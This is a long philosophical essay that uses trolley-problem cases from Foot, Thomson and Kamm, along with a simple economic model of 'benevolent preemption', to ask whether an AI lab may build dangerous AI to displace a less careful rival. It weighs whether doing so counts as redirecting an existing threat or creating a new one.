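# Building dangerous AI to displace a rival's: redirecting an existing threat or creating a new one

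## The question and the ideas it depends on

Some of the companies building the most advanced artificial intelligence believe it could kill a great many people, possibly everyone. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025), an economic study of the AI race, opens by quoting that statement. All three companies have continued to build advanced AI. A common defence is that somebody less careful would otherwise build it first.

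Whether the defence works depends partly on the facts and partly on what people may do to others for a good cause. Moral philosophers have studied the second question since the 1960s, largely through invented cases in which one person dies so that five may live. This report calls the developer that builds to pre-empt others the "careful lab", and the less cautious developer it hopes to pre-empt the "rival lab". These names reflect the careful lab's view of the situation, and it may be wrong about itself.

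### The pre-emption argument

Set out in steps, the defence runs like this:

1. A dangerous AI system is coming, whatever the careful lab does.
2. If the careful lab stands aside, a rival lab will build that system carelessly.
3. If the careful lab builds first, the rival lab will not build or run its own dangerous system. (This is displacement.)
4. The careful lab's system is less dangerous than the rival's would have been.
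5. So the careful lab may build.

*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) contains a short version of the argument. In this version, well-funded developers with worse aims are already pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do any intellectual work a person can) and will continue more or less unhindered, so developers with better intentions have reason not to hold back too much. The slogan is that the "good guys should get there first". But the paper's aim is at least to offer a counterbalance to the worse systems. This is weaker than premise 3, because a counterbalance leaves the rival's system running.

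Tan calls the reasoning "benevolent preemption" and gives it a formula. Let *V* be the value of a working system, *I* the cost of building it and *D* the cost of a catastrophe, which falls on everyone. Let π_self and π_rival be the probabilities that each lab's system turns out safe. If the first lab to deploy takes the whole prize, its gain from leading rather than following is

π_self·*V* − *I* + *D*(π_self − π_rival).

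The last term is the "saviour premium". When the labs are equally safe, the premium is zero and the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice, because the catastrophe would hit leader and follower alike. When a lab thinks itself safer, the premium grows with *D*, so the lab has more reason to hurry if it expects a worse catastrophe. Once the premium exceeds *I*, the lab has reason to build even a system that would earn nothing.

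The formula assumes premise 3, because in Tan's model the first deployment ends the game. Outside the model, a careful lab may build a system without displacing its rival's, leaving the world with two dangerous systems. Suppose, for illustration, that the rival's system has a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, the careful lab's has a 5 per cent chance, and the two dangers are independent. If displacement is certain, building cuts the total risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. If the chance of displacement is 50 per cent, the total risk is 14.5 per cent. If the chance is only 20 per cent, the total risk is 20.2 per cent, so the careful lab has made matters slightly worse even though its system is a quarter as risky as its rival's.

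Premises 2 and 4 also rest on the lab's judgement of itself. Tan links benevolent pre-emption to the "unilateralist's curse", in which each actor decides alone, trusts only itself, and adds to a danger that all of them wanted to reduce. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) finds similar circular reasoning in the excuse that a company must mistreat software copies of human brains to keep up with its competitors. If every company acts on that excuse, together they create the race they fear. The paper grants that this may not settle the matter. That seems right, since a lab that enters a race already under way cannot end it just by changing its own reasoning.

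### Three ways to displace a rival

Premise 3 could come true by quite different mechanisms, and the moral comparison shifts with them.

Suppose the race has one winner, as in Tan's model, where the first developer to deploy becomes so dominant that the follower's share of the prize is about zero. If the careful lab wins, it stops its rival with the dangerous system itself or with the power that the system gives it. The rival keeps building until then, so the careful lab adds a dangerous project for as long as the race lasts and removes the rival's only if it wins.

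A careful lab might instead draw customers, investors and researchers away from its rival. The rival would then have less money and fewer people, and its system would arrive later or be weaker. This is the closest the AI case comes to redirecting an existing threat, because some of the talent and capital that would have gone into the careless system goes into a safer one. The similarity is only partial, since a successful product can also attract new money to the whole field, including the rival. Labs also have less reason to rush if second place is worth having. In Tan's model with equally safe labs, the prize must be twice as large for pre-emption to be worthwhile when the follower can expect a quarter of the market as when it can expect nothing.

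The lab may instead build the system to gain influence. With a leading system, it can set an example of safe practice and get a hearing from legislators. The rival then builds something safer, or the law stops it. On this route, the benefit comes from the careful lab's standing, not from the danger of its system, and it depends on the decisions of legislators and competitors. Such a lab has to explain why it could not have gained the same influence without the dangerous system, a question that hardly arises for a lab trying to win outright.

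### The surgeon and the constraint

Even if all four premises are true and building lowers the total risk, the conclusion follows only with a further principle, roughly that a person may always do whatever leaves the least harm overall. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, accept something like this principle, but deontologists reject it because they think some acts are wrong even when their results are better.

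The standard case against the principle is about a surgeon. In the version that the American philosopher Judith Thomson made famous in *The Trolley Problem* (1985), five patients will die today without new organs. Two need a lung each, two need a kidney each and the fifth needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type has come in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks whether he will give up his organs, and he declines. Everyone Thomson asked said the surgeon may not cut him up without his consent, even though five deaths are worse than one.

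The moral restriction that stops the surgeon is called a constraint. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, use the word for a restriction that may require a person not to bring about the most good, and that does not come from special ties such as those between parent and child. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, adds that a constraint of this kind takes priority over the greater good, so people may pursue the good only in ways consistent with the constraint.

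Thomson also changes the story so that the surgeon made the five patients ill by giving them the wrong drug. If he does nothing, he will have killed five people. She thinks he still may not kill the young man to save them. By the same reasoning, a lab that had helped start the AI race would not be any more entitled to build dangerous AI because it wanted to put things right.

So a critic can accept every number in the lab's calculation and still reject its conclusion. But the critic then faces what philosophers call the paradox of deontology. If killing is so bad, it is odd for morality to forbid one killing that would prevent five. One reply is that each of us has a personal duty not to kill, which is different from a duty to keep the number of killings down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) reviews the main proposed solutions and finds problems with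 each.

Many deontologists also don't treat moral constraints as absolute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes threshold deontology, on which a constraint holds until the results of obeying it become dire enough, and then consequences determine what is right. For example, it might be wrong to torture an innocent person to save two lives but permissible to do so to save a thousand. A careful lab can argue that human extinction lies beyond any sensible threshold, and this is probably its strongest reply that doesn't rely on trolley cases.

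Once the stakes are high enough to override the constraint, the case for building the AI depends once more on comparing expected harms, with the same doubts about whether it would displace the rival's. The lab is then weighing one risk of catastrophe against another that it creates itself. Alternatives also matter, because McNaughton and Rawling mention cases where breaking the constraint is the only way to avoid catastrophe. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), which cites OpenAI's Charter on the danger of a race late in AI development with no time for precautions, proposes that the labs cooperate on safety research. If cooperation would slow the race enough, building first is not the only way to avoid catastrophe.

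### Infringed rights, means and side effects

Thomson explains the constraint by saying that the young man has a right not to be killed by the surgeon. But it is sometimes right to do what another person has a right that you not do. *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* (Spafford 2025) retells the usual example, in which a hiker caught in a mountain blizzard survives by breaking the window of an empty cabin. Nearly everyone agrees that she may break it. On one influential view, the owner's right still stands and the hiker justifiably infringes it, which is why she now owes him compensation for the window.

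Both halves of that view have opponents. Some philosophers hold that the owner's right never covered emergencies, so the hiker infringes nothing. Spafford himself doubts that an infringement always brings a special duty to compensate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of conflicting rights, Thomson defends the infringement view with the example of a starving man who rightly eats your pie. She argues that he should still apologise and pay for it if he can, and that this is hard to explain if you had no right to the pie.

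The idea matters for the AI case because it allows a position between innocence and guilt. A lab's defender can admit that building the system infringes the rights of the people it endangers, but maintain that the infringement is justified. The lab may then owe those people something, even if all goes well. A further question is whether a mere risk infringes anyone's rights. In *The Trolley Problem*, a collection that shares its title with Thomson's article, Lillehammer introduces a chapter by Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless. They argue that imposing a risk is itself a kind of harm and that innocent people have a right against it, though other considerations can defeat that right. Without some such view, constraints would hardly apply to a lab whose system will most likely hurt nobody.

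How harm comes about also matters. According to the doctrine of double effect, a person may sometimes cause harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. A side effect here is a result that the agent foresees but that does not help achieve the agent's aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates this with two bomber pilots who kill equal numbers of civilians. The terror bomber kills them to break the enemy's will, while the tactical bomber attacks a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. Under the doctrine, the terror bomber acts wrongly, but the tactical bomber may be excused, provided that the target is important enough and he tries to limit the deaths.

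Thomson considers a rough test for whether an agent uses a victim as a means, though she eventually finds it too simple. The test is whether the agent could still succeed if the victim vanished just before the agent acted. The surgeon could save nobody without the young man, but the careful lab could still finish first if the people its system might kill were gone. Since the lab does not need anyone to come to harm, it seems mistaken to complain that it uses people as the surgeon does.

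This doesn't show that the lab's action is permissible, because harmful side effects can be forbidden too. Thomson borrows a case from the British philosopher Philippa Foot, in which a hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but making it will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who can't be moved. The sixth patient's death does nothing to help the five, yet Thomson still thinks it is clear that the hospital may not make the gas. The careful lab is more like this hospital than like the surgeon, since it too makes something to protect people, and making it creates a new danger.

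### Two descriptions of the same lab

The lab's defender therefore needs a case where someone may cause a death to prevent more deaths. The best known is the runaway trolley, which most people think a bystander may turn from a track with five people on it to a track with one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one exception some deontologists make to the ban on killing is that a person may redirect "a presently existing threat" from many people to a few. The same passage adds that a person may not set a trolley moving towards the one to save the five.

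A threat here is something that will harm people unless someone stops or diverts it. It is an existing threat if it is already heading toward someone regardless of what the agent does, and a new threat if it would not have existed without the agent's action. Redirecting a threat means making the same thing threaten different people instead.

A sympathetic description of the careful lab says that it redirects an existing threat, because dangerous AI is coming anyway and the lab takes control to make the result less harmful. A critical description says that the lab creates a new threat, because its system would not exist if the lab had not built it, and the rival's system remains a threat unless the lab succeeds in displacing it.

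The answer depends largely on how one counts threats. There is one threat, which the lab redirects, if the threat is dangerous AI in general, but there are two if a threat is a particular system trained by particular people on particular machines. Thomson conceded that "same threat" is vague, and hoped that wherever it is unclear whether the threat is the same, it will also be unclear whether the act is permissible.

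It is also unclear what counts as an "existing" threat. Thomson imagines a villain who will bring a ceiling down on five people unless we send lethal fumes into a room with one person in it. She holds that we may not, partly because no ceiling threatens the five yet. Even if the villain himself counts as the threat, sending the fumes does not redirect him towards the one. A rival lab that has only announced a plan resembles the villain, while a rival with a half-trained system looks more like a runaway trolley.

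Seven cases test the comparison, one feature at a time. The runaway trolley shows when a person may turn an existing threat towards fewer people. Sending a second trolley to stop the first keeps the numbers the same, so it tests whether it matters that the death comes from a new threat. Moving the five to safety and thereby starting a rock slide tests whether a new threat is easier to justify when the rescue itself causes it. The wartime decisions to steer flying bombs and to build the atomic bomb allow a comparison between redirecting a threat and building one, when the people deciding had to guess what the enemy would do. Taking a weapons job to keep it from a keener person tests how much "someone worse would do it" can justify. Operating on a patient who has not agreed tests whether lowering people's own risk can replace asking for their consent. This matters especially for AI because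 the people a lab endangers are largely the people it means to protect. The record of OpenAI and Anthropic tests premise 3 by showing whether labs that set out to get ahead of less careful ones have held anyone back.

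## Turning a runaway trolley towards fewer people

The runaway trolley entered philosophy as an aside in an argument about abortion. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) tested the doctrine that Catholic writers used to decide when a doctor may do something that kills a fetus. She compared two cases that each involve a choice between one death and five. In the first, rioters hold five hostages and demand that a judge punish someone for a crime. Nobody knows who committed it, and the judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the second, the driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two narrow tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one. Foot assumed we would say "without hesitation" that the driver should steer towards the one man, though most of us would be appalled if the judge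 framed anybody.

Double effect offers an explanation, since the judge aims at a death and the driver only foresees one. Foot points out that the driver wouldn't go after the man on the track if he escaped, whereas the judge needs his victim to die. But she no longer thought that this difference settled which acts are permissible, partly because the hospital may not make its gas even though the death would be a side effect. She instead distinguished negative duties, which are duties not to injure people, from positive duties, which are duties to help them, a term she stretched to cover acts of charity. In general, she held, the duty not to injure is stricter.

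The driver has a negative duty to the five and another to the one. He can't keep both, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge has a positive duty to rescue the hostages, but he could rescue them only by breaking his negative duty to the innocent man. Numbers matter again when a doctor has a single large dose of a scarce drug, enough for one very sick patient or for five others who need less. Neither choice injures anyone, and Foot thinks the doctor should save the five.

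This is a problem for the careful lab, because its rival would cause the disaster it hopes to prevent. Foot says our duty not to injure people is stricter than our duty to prevent others from injuring them. If building a dangerous system counts as injuring the people it endangers, the lab is in the judge's position. It could claim the driver's permission only if it would otherwise cause the larger harm itself.

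### The bystander at the switch

Foot's explanation has a problem when the person who has to choose isn't driving. *Murderer At The Switch* (Mahon, 2021) traces how Thomson developed such a case. In her first version, from 1976, the trolley driver dies of shock and a passenger can take over. In her 1985 version, the driver sees five workmen ahead, finds that the brakes don't work, and faints. The choice falls to a passer-by beside the track, who is standing next to a switch that would send the trolley onto a side track, where it would kill one workman.

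Thomson thought that the passer-by may throw the switch, although doing so kills one person and walking on would only let five die. Foot's reasoning implies that he may not, because his negative duty not to kill should outweigh his positive duty to save the five, just as the judge's does.

She could see why some people feel a difference between the driver and the bystander. The trolley company has made the driver responsible for other people's safety, while the bystander is a private person who happens to be there. Even so, she held that anyone who sees a trolley, a boulder or an avalanche heading for five people may "take charge, take responsibility" and deflect it onto one. This holds no matter who set the threat moving, so a bystander may turn the trolley even if a villain started it.

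A lab's defender can use the bystander case to answer two complaints. One is that nobody appointed the lab to protect the world, which is equally true of the bystander. The other is that the danger comes from a rival's recklessness, but that doesn't make it wrong to turn the danger aside. Thomson warns, though, that whoever takes charge runs a "moral risk", because some fact he doesn't know may make it wrong to turn the trolley. In her example, the five are gangsters in workmen's clothes who have tied the one man to the side track. A lab is far more exposed to this kind of error than someone who can see both tracks, because it has to estimate how dangerous two unfinished systems will be and guess what its competitor would have done if the lab had stayed out.

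### What makes it permissible to turn the trolley

Thomson then needed to explain why the bystander may kill one person to save five when the surgeon may not. She rejected the explanation that only the surgeon uses his victim, because of a case in which the side track loops back towards the five. There, only the body of the one man, who is very large, will stop the trolley from reaching them, so the bystander needs his victim as much as the surgeon does. Thomson thought the extra track could hardly make it wrong to turn the trolley.

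Thomson also doubts that the bystander leaves the workman's rights intact. She rejects the argument that track workers accept the risk of being run down when they take the job, because nobody asked them to accept it and turning the trolley would be just as permissible if all six people were small children. The workman "did not volunteer his life", she says, and the bystander volunteered it for him. So she grants, for the sake of finding a solution, that the bystander and the surgeon both infringe their victim's right to life. She then needs a fact that justifies the bystander but not the surgeon. Saving four lives can't be that fact, because the surgeon also saves four.

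Thomson first points out that the bystander saves the five by making the thing that threatens them threaten the one instead. Organ failure threatens the surgeon's patients, but he doesn't make it threaten the young man. In her second example of redirecting a threat, a heating system next door to a hospital sends lethal fumes towards a room with five people in it, and she thinks we may deflect the fumes towards a room with one. The trolley and the fumes will both do harm whatever anyone does, and the person who intervenes only changes how many people they harm. Thomson's "distributive exemption" permits us to make a burden that is already falling on five people fall on one instead.

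The exemption also requires that the means of redirecting the threat not infringe a stringent right. Thomson illustrates this with a man on a footbridge over the track, who is heavy enough to stop the trolley if someone pushes him in front of it. Pushing him also makes the trolley threaten one person instead of five, but everyone she asked said that it would be wrong. On her account, shoving a man off a bridge infringes a stringent right of his even if he lands unhurt, whereas the bystander who turns the trolley would not wrong the workman at all if it somehow missed him.

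Thomson holds that a person's means include everything he must succeed in doing for the trolley to threaten the one. This is her reply to a critic who might propose wobbling the low handrail the man is leaning on, instead of shoving him, on the grounds that wobbling a handrail infringes nobody's rights. The plan works only if the wobbling topples the man, so toppling him is also part of the means.

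Suppose the bystander would infringe only a lesser right of the workman's, because he has to cross the workman's land to reach the switch or can only work it with the workman's nail file. Thomson wasn't sure that he may go ahead, but she deferred to people who found it clear that he may. She was much firmer about her next case. The side track has been out of use for ten years, and the Mayor has put picnic tables on it and invited patients from the city hospital to eat there, guaranteeing that no trolley will ever come that way. A patient is having lunch on the track when a trolley runs out of control towards five workmen, and the Mayor is standing by the switch. Thomson thought it plain that the Mayor may not turn the trolley, because the patient relied on an official promise and so has a right against the Mayor in particular. She was greatly surprised that some people disagreed.

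According to Mahon, the five workmen in the 1976 version of this case knew about the danger and earned extra pay for it. At the time, Thomson thought that one may turn a trolley only if the person on the side track has no stronger claim against it than the others. She also considered a schoolboy who had climbed a fence and ignored the warning signs to play on the side track, and thought that one must turn the trolley towards him.

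An AI lab's means are easier to defend than one might expect. Training a model doesn't involve pushing anyone off a bridge, and if the model proves harmless, training it infringed no stringent right, unless imposing a risk is itself an infringement. Training on people's writing without their permission may infringe their property rights, but that infringement is closer to borrowing the nail file. The comparison with the Mayor is more troubling. Suppose a lab has promised not to build systems above a certain level of danger, and legislators have held back from regulating it because they trusted the promise. If the lab then builds such a system to get ahead of a rival, it breaks an assurance that other people relied on. A company that had made no such promise might be permitted to build the system even though this lab no longer is.

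The exemption also has a weakness, which Thomson pointed out. She did not find it "clear why there should be an exemption" for making a burden fall on fewer people and for nothing else. She defended it on the grounds that the burden would do harm anyway and that the exemption agrees with our verdicts about cases. Agreement with our verdicts is decent evidence when nearly everyone shares them, but it helps much less with an AI lab, because people dispute the verdict there. To extend the exemption to a lab, we need to know what the exemption is for. Thomson did not explain this, and she described her exemption as "very conservative". Kamm has since proposed a principle that might explain it.

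### Thomson changes her mind

In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson decided that the bystander may not turn the trolley after all. Her argument adds a third track. The bystander can do nothing, send the trolley to the right and kill one workman, or send it to the left, where he is standing himself. Thomson thinks he may not choose the workman. She asks "how dare he" turn the trolley onto someone else when he could turn it onto himself (quoted in Di Nucci, *Self-Sacrifice and the Trolley Problem*). If he wants to do a good deed and is able to make the sacrifice it requires, he must make it himself. But morality doesn't require anyone to give up his life for five strangers, so he may also leave the switch alone.

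Thomson then removes the third track, so the bystander can no longer turn the trolley onto himself. Most bystanders would not have done so, and she says such a person can't "decently regard himself as entitled" to force on someone else a sacrifice he would have refused to make. A few heroic bystanders would have made it, but they may not turn the trolley either, because the workman hasn't agreed to die and doesn't have to agree. Only the driver may turn it, and Thomson thinks he is obliged to, because he would otherwise kill five people himself, which would be unjust. This is roughly the explanation Foot had given forty years earlier.

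Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, objects that people can lack the standing to do something that is nevertheless right. Someone who wouldn't accept even a blackened toenail to save five lives perhaps can't decently feel entitled to blacken another person's toenail to save them, but he certainly ought to do it rather than let five people die. Similarly, a president who dodged the draft when he was young might be a hypocrite to bring one in now, but whether the country should have a draft depends on the case for and against it. Shaver's objection seems right. Hypocrisy is a fault in the person at the switch, who, as Shaver points out, could always find someone less compromised to decide.

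Kamm agrees with Thomson that nobody has to die for the five, but she distinguishes making a sacrifice from imposing one on someone else. She thinks I may shield five people from the trolley even though I know it will bounce off the shield and kill someone else. I may do this even if I would never have shielded them had the trolley been going to bounce towards me. The person it hits hasn't consented, so the example also counts against Thomson's argument about the heroic bystander. Kamm thinks fairness does require the bystander to accept that someone else could permissibly turn a trolley onto him.

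Kamm thinks it also follows that the workman may send the trolley back the way it came if he can, although the bystander did nothing wrong. A lab that relies on Kamm's defence of the bystander would therefore have no grounds to complain if the people it endangers tried to stop it by law, even if it is permitted to build its system.

Kamm's most damaging objection is about the driver, who on Thomson's later theory may kill one person because he would otherwise kill five. Suppose he can stop the trolley only by pressing a button that topples a heavy man from a bridge into its path. He would still be killing one instead of five, but Kamm thinks he plainly may not press the button. So how he kills must matter, even when he would otherwise kill more people. If so, it is natural to think that turning the trolley is one of the acceptable ways, for the bystander as well as the driver.

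Other philosophers have also defended Thomson's earlier view. Graham (2017), in *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, calls her later position illuminating but mistaken. FitzPatrick (2023), in *Shunted trolleys and other diversions*, argues that a minor revision of Foot's theory can allow the bystander to turn the trolley. Lillehammer describes this solution as resting on reasonable norms for sharing the risk of death in public spaces. On the other side, Mahon argues that Kant's moral theory forbids throwing the switch. Di Nucci found that people who had just considered the three-track case were much less willing to turn the trolley in the ordinary case.

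The critics seem to have the better argument, so the bystander is probably still permitted to turn the trolley. But Thomson's third track is still a reason to ask whether an AI company could reduce the danger by sacrificing something of its own. Kamm doesn't think it is always wrong to impose a loss on others that one refuses to bear oneself. But she also mentions that it would be wrong to kill a murderer if one could stop him by shooting him in the leg. By the same reasoning, a lab that could hold back its rival in some less dangerous way, perhaps by giving up revenue or a lead over its competitors, would not be permitted to do so by building dangerous AI.

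### Is the lab a driver or a bystander?

The lab's role matters little if anyone may turn a trolley. But if Thomson's later view is correct, only someone who would otherwise kill the five may turn it, so the role becomes very important. Oddly, a lab would then have a better case for building its own dangerous AI if it had helped to cause the existing danger.

Some labs helped to start the race to build dangerous AI. Critics of Anthropic say that its founders, through their earlier work on language models at OpenAI, sped up the race that they now hope to make safer. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* reports the resignation of an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, who wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". This is one departing employee's judgement, and it doesn't establish who started the race.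 Still, a company in the race is hardly a passer-by, and a lab whose founders helped to start it is closer to the trolley's driver.

But founders who have left their old company no longer control what it builds, so they aren't quite like the trolley's driver either. Kamm has a case that fits them better. A driver is thrown clear of his runaway trolley and lands beside a switch. He is no longer driving, so if he does nothing he will be letting the five die. But because he started the trolley, he will also have killed them once they are dead. Kamm believes he is permitted to throw the switch.

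Someone who agrees with Thomson's later view about bystanders could make an exception for this driver by slightly changing Foot's rule: one may not kill merely to avoid letting others die, but one may kill to avoid becoming their killer. Under this rule, the founders of a careful lab might be permitted to do something an outsider may not, if what they did was comparable to turning the trolley.

Thomson's case of a surgeon who made his own patients ill shows that the amended rule needs limits. Even if he poisoned the five deliberately, because they had named him in their wills, and is now sorry, he may not operate on the young man. Thomson's explanation is that the poisoning is in the past, so the surgeon can now only kill the young man or let it become true that he killed the five. Killing the young man would save five lives and leave the surgeon with a better moral record, but neither result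 entitles him to infringe the young man's right to life. But she thinks a surgeon may operate if he is somehow forced to choose, here and now, between poisoning five people and fatally operating on one.

The thrown driver may therefore turn his trolley, but the surgeon may not operate, though both put five people in danger. To explain this, Kamm is tempted by the general claim that a person gets no special permission to kill fewer people from the fact that he will otherwise unjustly kill more. That fact may give him an excuse if he does wrong, and it may oblige him to do what a bystander would be free not to do. It may also allow him to sacrifice more of his own. Kamm suggests that he might be permitted to spend his wealth on saving his potential victims even if this left his family seriously deprived, which a bystander perhaps may not do. Thomson's later view is harsher still, and holds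 that a driver who can turn the trolley onto himself has a duty to do so.

Founders who helped to start the AI race are in much the same position. They have more reason than an outsider to try to stop it, and they should be more willing to spend their own money and give up their own advantage to do so. If redirecting the danger is permissible, they may be obliged to do it. But their role in starting the race gives them no extra right to create a second danger.

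## Sending a second trolley to stop the first

In *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1976) compared turning a danger aside with creating another one to stop it. She imagined two American presidents, Harry and Irving, who each learn that the Russians have launched an atom bomb towards New York. Harry can save New York only by deflecting the bomb onto Worcester, a much smaller city. Irving can't deflect the bomb, and can destroy it only by dropping an American atom bomb on Worcester. Both presidents go ahead, with the same results. Yet Barnwell (2010), in *Trolley Cases and Being “in the Realm”*, reports that people typically accept what Harry does and reject what Irving does.

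Irving's position is uncomfortably like the careful lab's. Somebody else has sent a terrible weapon that he can't steer, so he sets off one of his own.

In 1976 Thomson thought the difference lay in what each president acts on. Harry does something to the threat, while Irving does something to people. She admitted that this was unclear, and Harry also does something to the people of Worcester. By 1985 she thought she had been "blundering around in the dark" in the earlier paper. Barnwell states her idea more precisely, as the difference between diverting an existing threat and stopping it by bringing a new threat to bear on someone. On that wording, a lab that trains its own dangerous model is like Irving.

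Irving knows that his bomb will destroy Worcester, whereas the lab may expect its system to hurt nobody, and this difference favors the lab. Suppose Irving had an interceptor missile that would bring down the Russian bomb but had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exploding over Worcester. Few people would tell him not to fire it, so a ban on new threats can't sensibly cover every small risk. But the labs in question think their systems could kill a great many people. Irving's decision would be much harder if the interceptor had a one-in-twenty chance of destroying Worcester, and harder still if the explosion might also destroy New York.

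### Two trolleys and a bomb

Cases about atom bombs involve war and whole cities, which may affect how we react. Kamm's Two-Trolleys case is simpler. One trolley is heading for five people. A second is on a track where it would harm nobody, but a bystander can turn it so that it knocks the first away from the five. On its way, it will run over one person, whose death does nothing to save the five. Kamm doubts that people would think the bystander is permitted to turn the second trolley.

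She uses the case against Thomson's later view. Thomson had decided that a bystander may not turn even the ordinary trolley, so she had to explain why many people think otherwise. Thomson suggested that people mind a killing less when the killer assaults the victim less drastically, and merely turning a trolley doesn't seem drastic. But a bystander who sends in a second trolley also merely turns a trolley. If Thomson's explanation were right, people should approve of that too, and even of turning a second trolley so that it runs up onto a bridge and knocks a heavy man into the path of the first.

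Two-Trolleys is useful here because it leaves so little else to explain the verdict. The bystander throws the same sort of switch as before, kills one person with the same sort of vehicle and saves the same number of people. If what he does is still wrong, the obvious suspect is that the trolley that kills the one was no danger to anybody until he turned it. (Kamm's own explanation is subtler, and depends on how the death and the rescue are connected.)

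In a related case, a driver can stop his own runaway trolley by setting off a bomb, but a piece of the bomb will kill someone nearby. Kamm thinks he must not set it off, even though he will otherwise run over five people himself and would be allowed to turn the trolley onto one person. Founders who helped start the AI race have no better justification than this driver for creating a new threat.

Kamm's verdict is less strict when the harm is indirect. She thinks it would perhaps be permissible to send the second trolley if it hit nobody but dislodged rocks as it moved, and the rocks fell and killed someone. A lab might appeal to this if its own system were harmless and only the disturbance it caused were dangerous. The lab couldn't use it to defend a system that might itself kill people.

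Refusing to send a second trolley can also lead to more deaths. *Frances Kamm and the Metaphysics of Morality* describes a case from the American philosopher Peter Unger, in which a trolley is heading for six people. Someone can turn it onto a side track, killing three people, or divert another runaway trolley into its path, killing the two people on board, who would otherwise have been fine. Anyone who permits turning the first trolley but forbids the collision has to accept three deaths instead of two. Keeping the constraint may justify the extra death. But if building a dangerous AI system really did make human extinction less likely, refusing to build it could lead to a far greater loss, and the lab's defender would again be arguing that constraints give way when enough is at stake.

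### Gas and fumes

In Foot's hospital case, making a gas would save five patients, but the fumes would kill a sixth. The hospital may not make the gas, so even an unintended death can make an act wrong. Turning the trolley also saves five people and kills one as a side effect, but it seems permissible. In her earlier work, Kamm concentrated on this contrast, while most philosophers had concentrated on the surgeon or the man on the bridge.

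Foot's five patients are at risk from their own illnesses. In case that makes a difference, Thomson changes the story so that all six patients are recovering and the ceiling is about to fall on five of them. The staff can hold it up by pumping a support mechanism, but pumping will release lethal fumes into the sixth patient's room. Thomson thinks the staff clearly may not do this. Yet if fumes are already drifting towards five patients, she thinks the staff may deflect them into one patient's room, although this also kills one patient with poisonous fumes.

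The two versions still don't match perfectly, because the five face a ceiling in one and fumes in the other. We can fix this by having fumes drift towards the five in both. In one version the staff deflect the fumes with a fan, and in the other they neutralise them with a machine whose own exhaust will kill the patient next door. Running the machine still seems worse than using the fan, but the difference is less striking than it was with the ceiling, which is a reason not to rely on it too heavily.

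The agent's intentions don't seem to explain the difference either. Kamm imagines a driver who turns his trolley away from five people only because his enemy is on the other track and he wants him dead. She thinks the driver is still permitted to turn it, whereas a hospital with the best of motives is not permitted to make the gas. People often argue about whether the founders of AI companies are sincere. If Kamm is right, sincerity matters a good deal to what we should think of the founders, but much less to whether they are permitted to build dangerous AI.

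The developers could also say that they are defending themselves, since a rival's catastrophe would kill them along with everyone else. Kamm considers whether the five patients may release the gas themselves when it is their only cure but will kill another person as a side effect, and she thinks they may not. So a lab can't justify building dangerous AI just by pointing out that its own people are in danger.

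### Is the line arbitrary?

In *Thomson and the Trolley* (1992), the American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza objected that the line between existing and new threats yields arbitrary verdicts. The objection is understandable from the victim's side. The workman on the side track and the man on the second trolley's route are each safe until somebody throws a switch and a trolley kills him so that five strangers can live. Neither seems to have a reason to care whether that trolley was already heading for the five.

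Another of Unger's cases, which Barnwell retells, makes the problem worse. Someone saves five people from an empty runaway trolley by making a second empty trolley collide with it. Both trolleys derail, go down a hill and across a road into a garden, and kill a man asleep in his hammock. According to Unger, most people say this was wrong. Only the first trolley was already heading for the five. If only the distinction between existing and new threats mattered, the rescue would be permissible if the first trolley killed the man and wrong if the second did, but nobody would judge it that way.

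A year before the joint paper, Fischer's *Tooley and the Trolley* (1991) raised a more radical possibility. In his example, a hospital can save five dying people with information from a scan of a visitor's brain, but the scan will kill the visitor. Fischer thinks that if it is bad for a surgeon to cut the visitor up for organs, the scan is just as bad. But one could also say that the scan hardly differs from the bystander's case, since both involve directing something deadly at somebody, whether a train or rays. If both comparisons hold, the bystander and the surgeon are in the same position. Fischer suggests that it may be permissible to save the five in every case. He calls this "scandalous and surprising" and says that he hasn't argued for it.

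This would help the careful lab's case, but it would also help the surgeon's. Someone who agrees that the cases are alike could just as well conclude that all of them are wrong, which is close to Thomson's later view of the bystander. The scan is also a poor test of whether new threats are worse, because the hospital needs the visitor's brain, whereas nobody needs the man whom the second trolley runs over.

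Thomson would probably answer the hammock case by saying that a useful distinction can have blurred edges. That's reasonable, but it doesn't tell the man in the hammock why the distinction matters. A better reply starts from what happens when a rescue fails. If Harry fails to deflect the Russian bomb, he loses New York, which he would have lost anyway, whereas Irving loses both cities if his bomb goes off and doesn't stop the Russian one.

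The same is true of trolleys. Let *p* be the probability that the rescue works. If a bystander tries to turn a trolley from five people onto one, and the trolley simply carries on when the switch fails, the expected number of deaths is

*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*.

This is never more than the five who would have died if he had done nothing. If he sends in a second trolley, which runs over the one person whether or not it then stops the first, the expected number is

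1 + 5(1 − *p*) = 6 − 5*p*.

Sending the second trolley is worse than doing nothing whenever *p* is below one in five, and it can leave six people dead. Someone who redirects a threat works with an existing danger, while someone who creates a threat first adds to the danger and hopes to remove more than they added.

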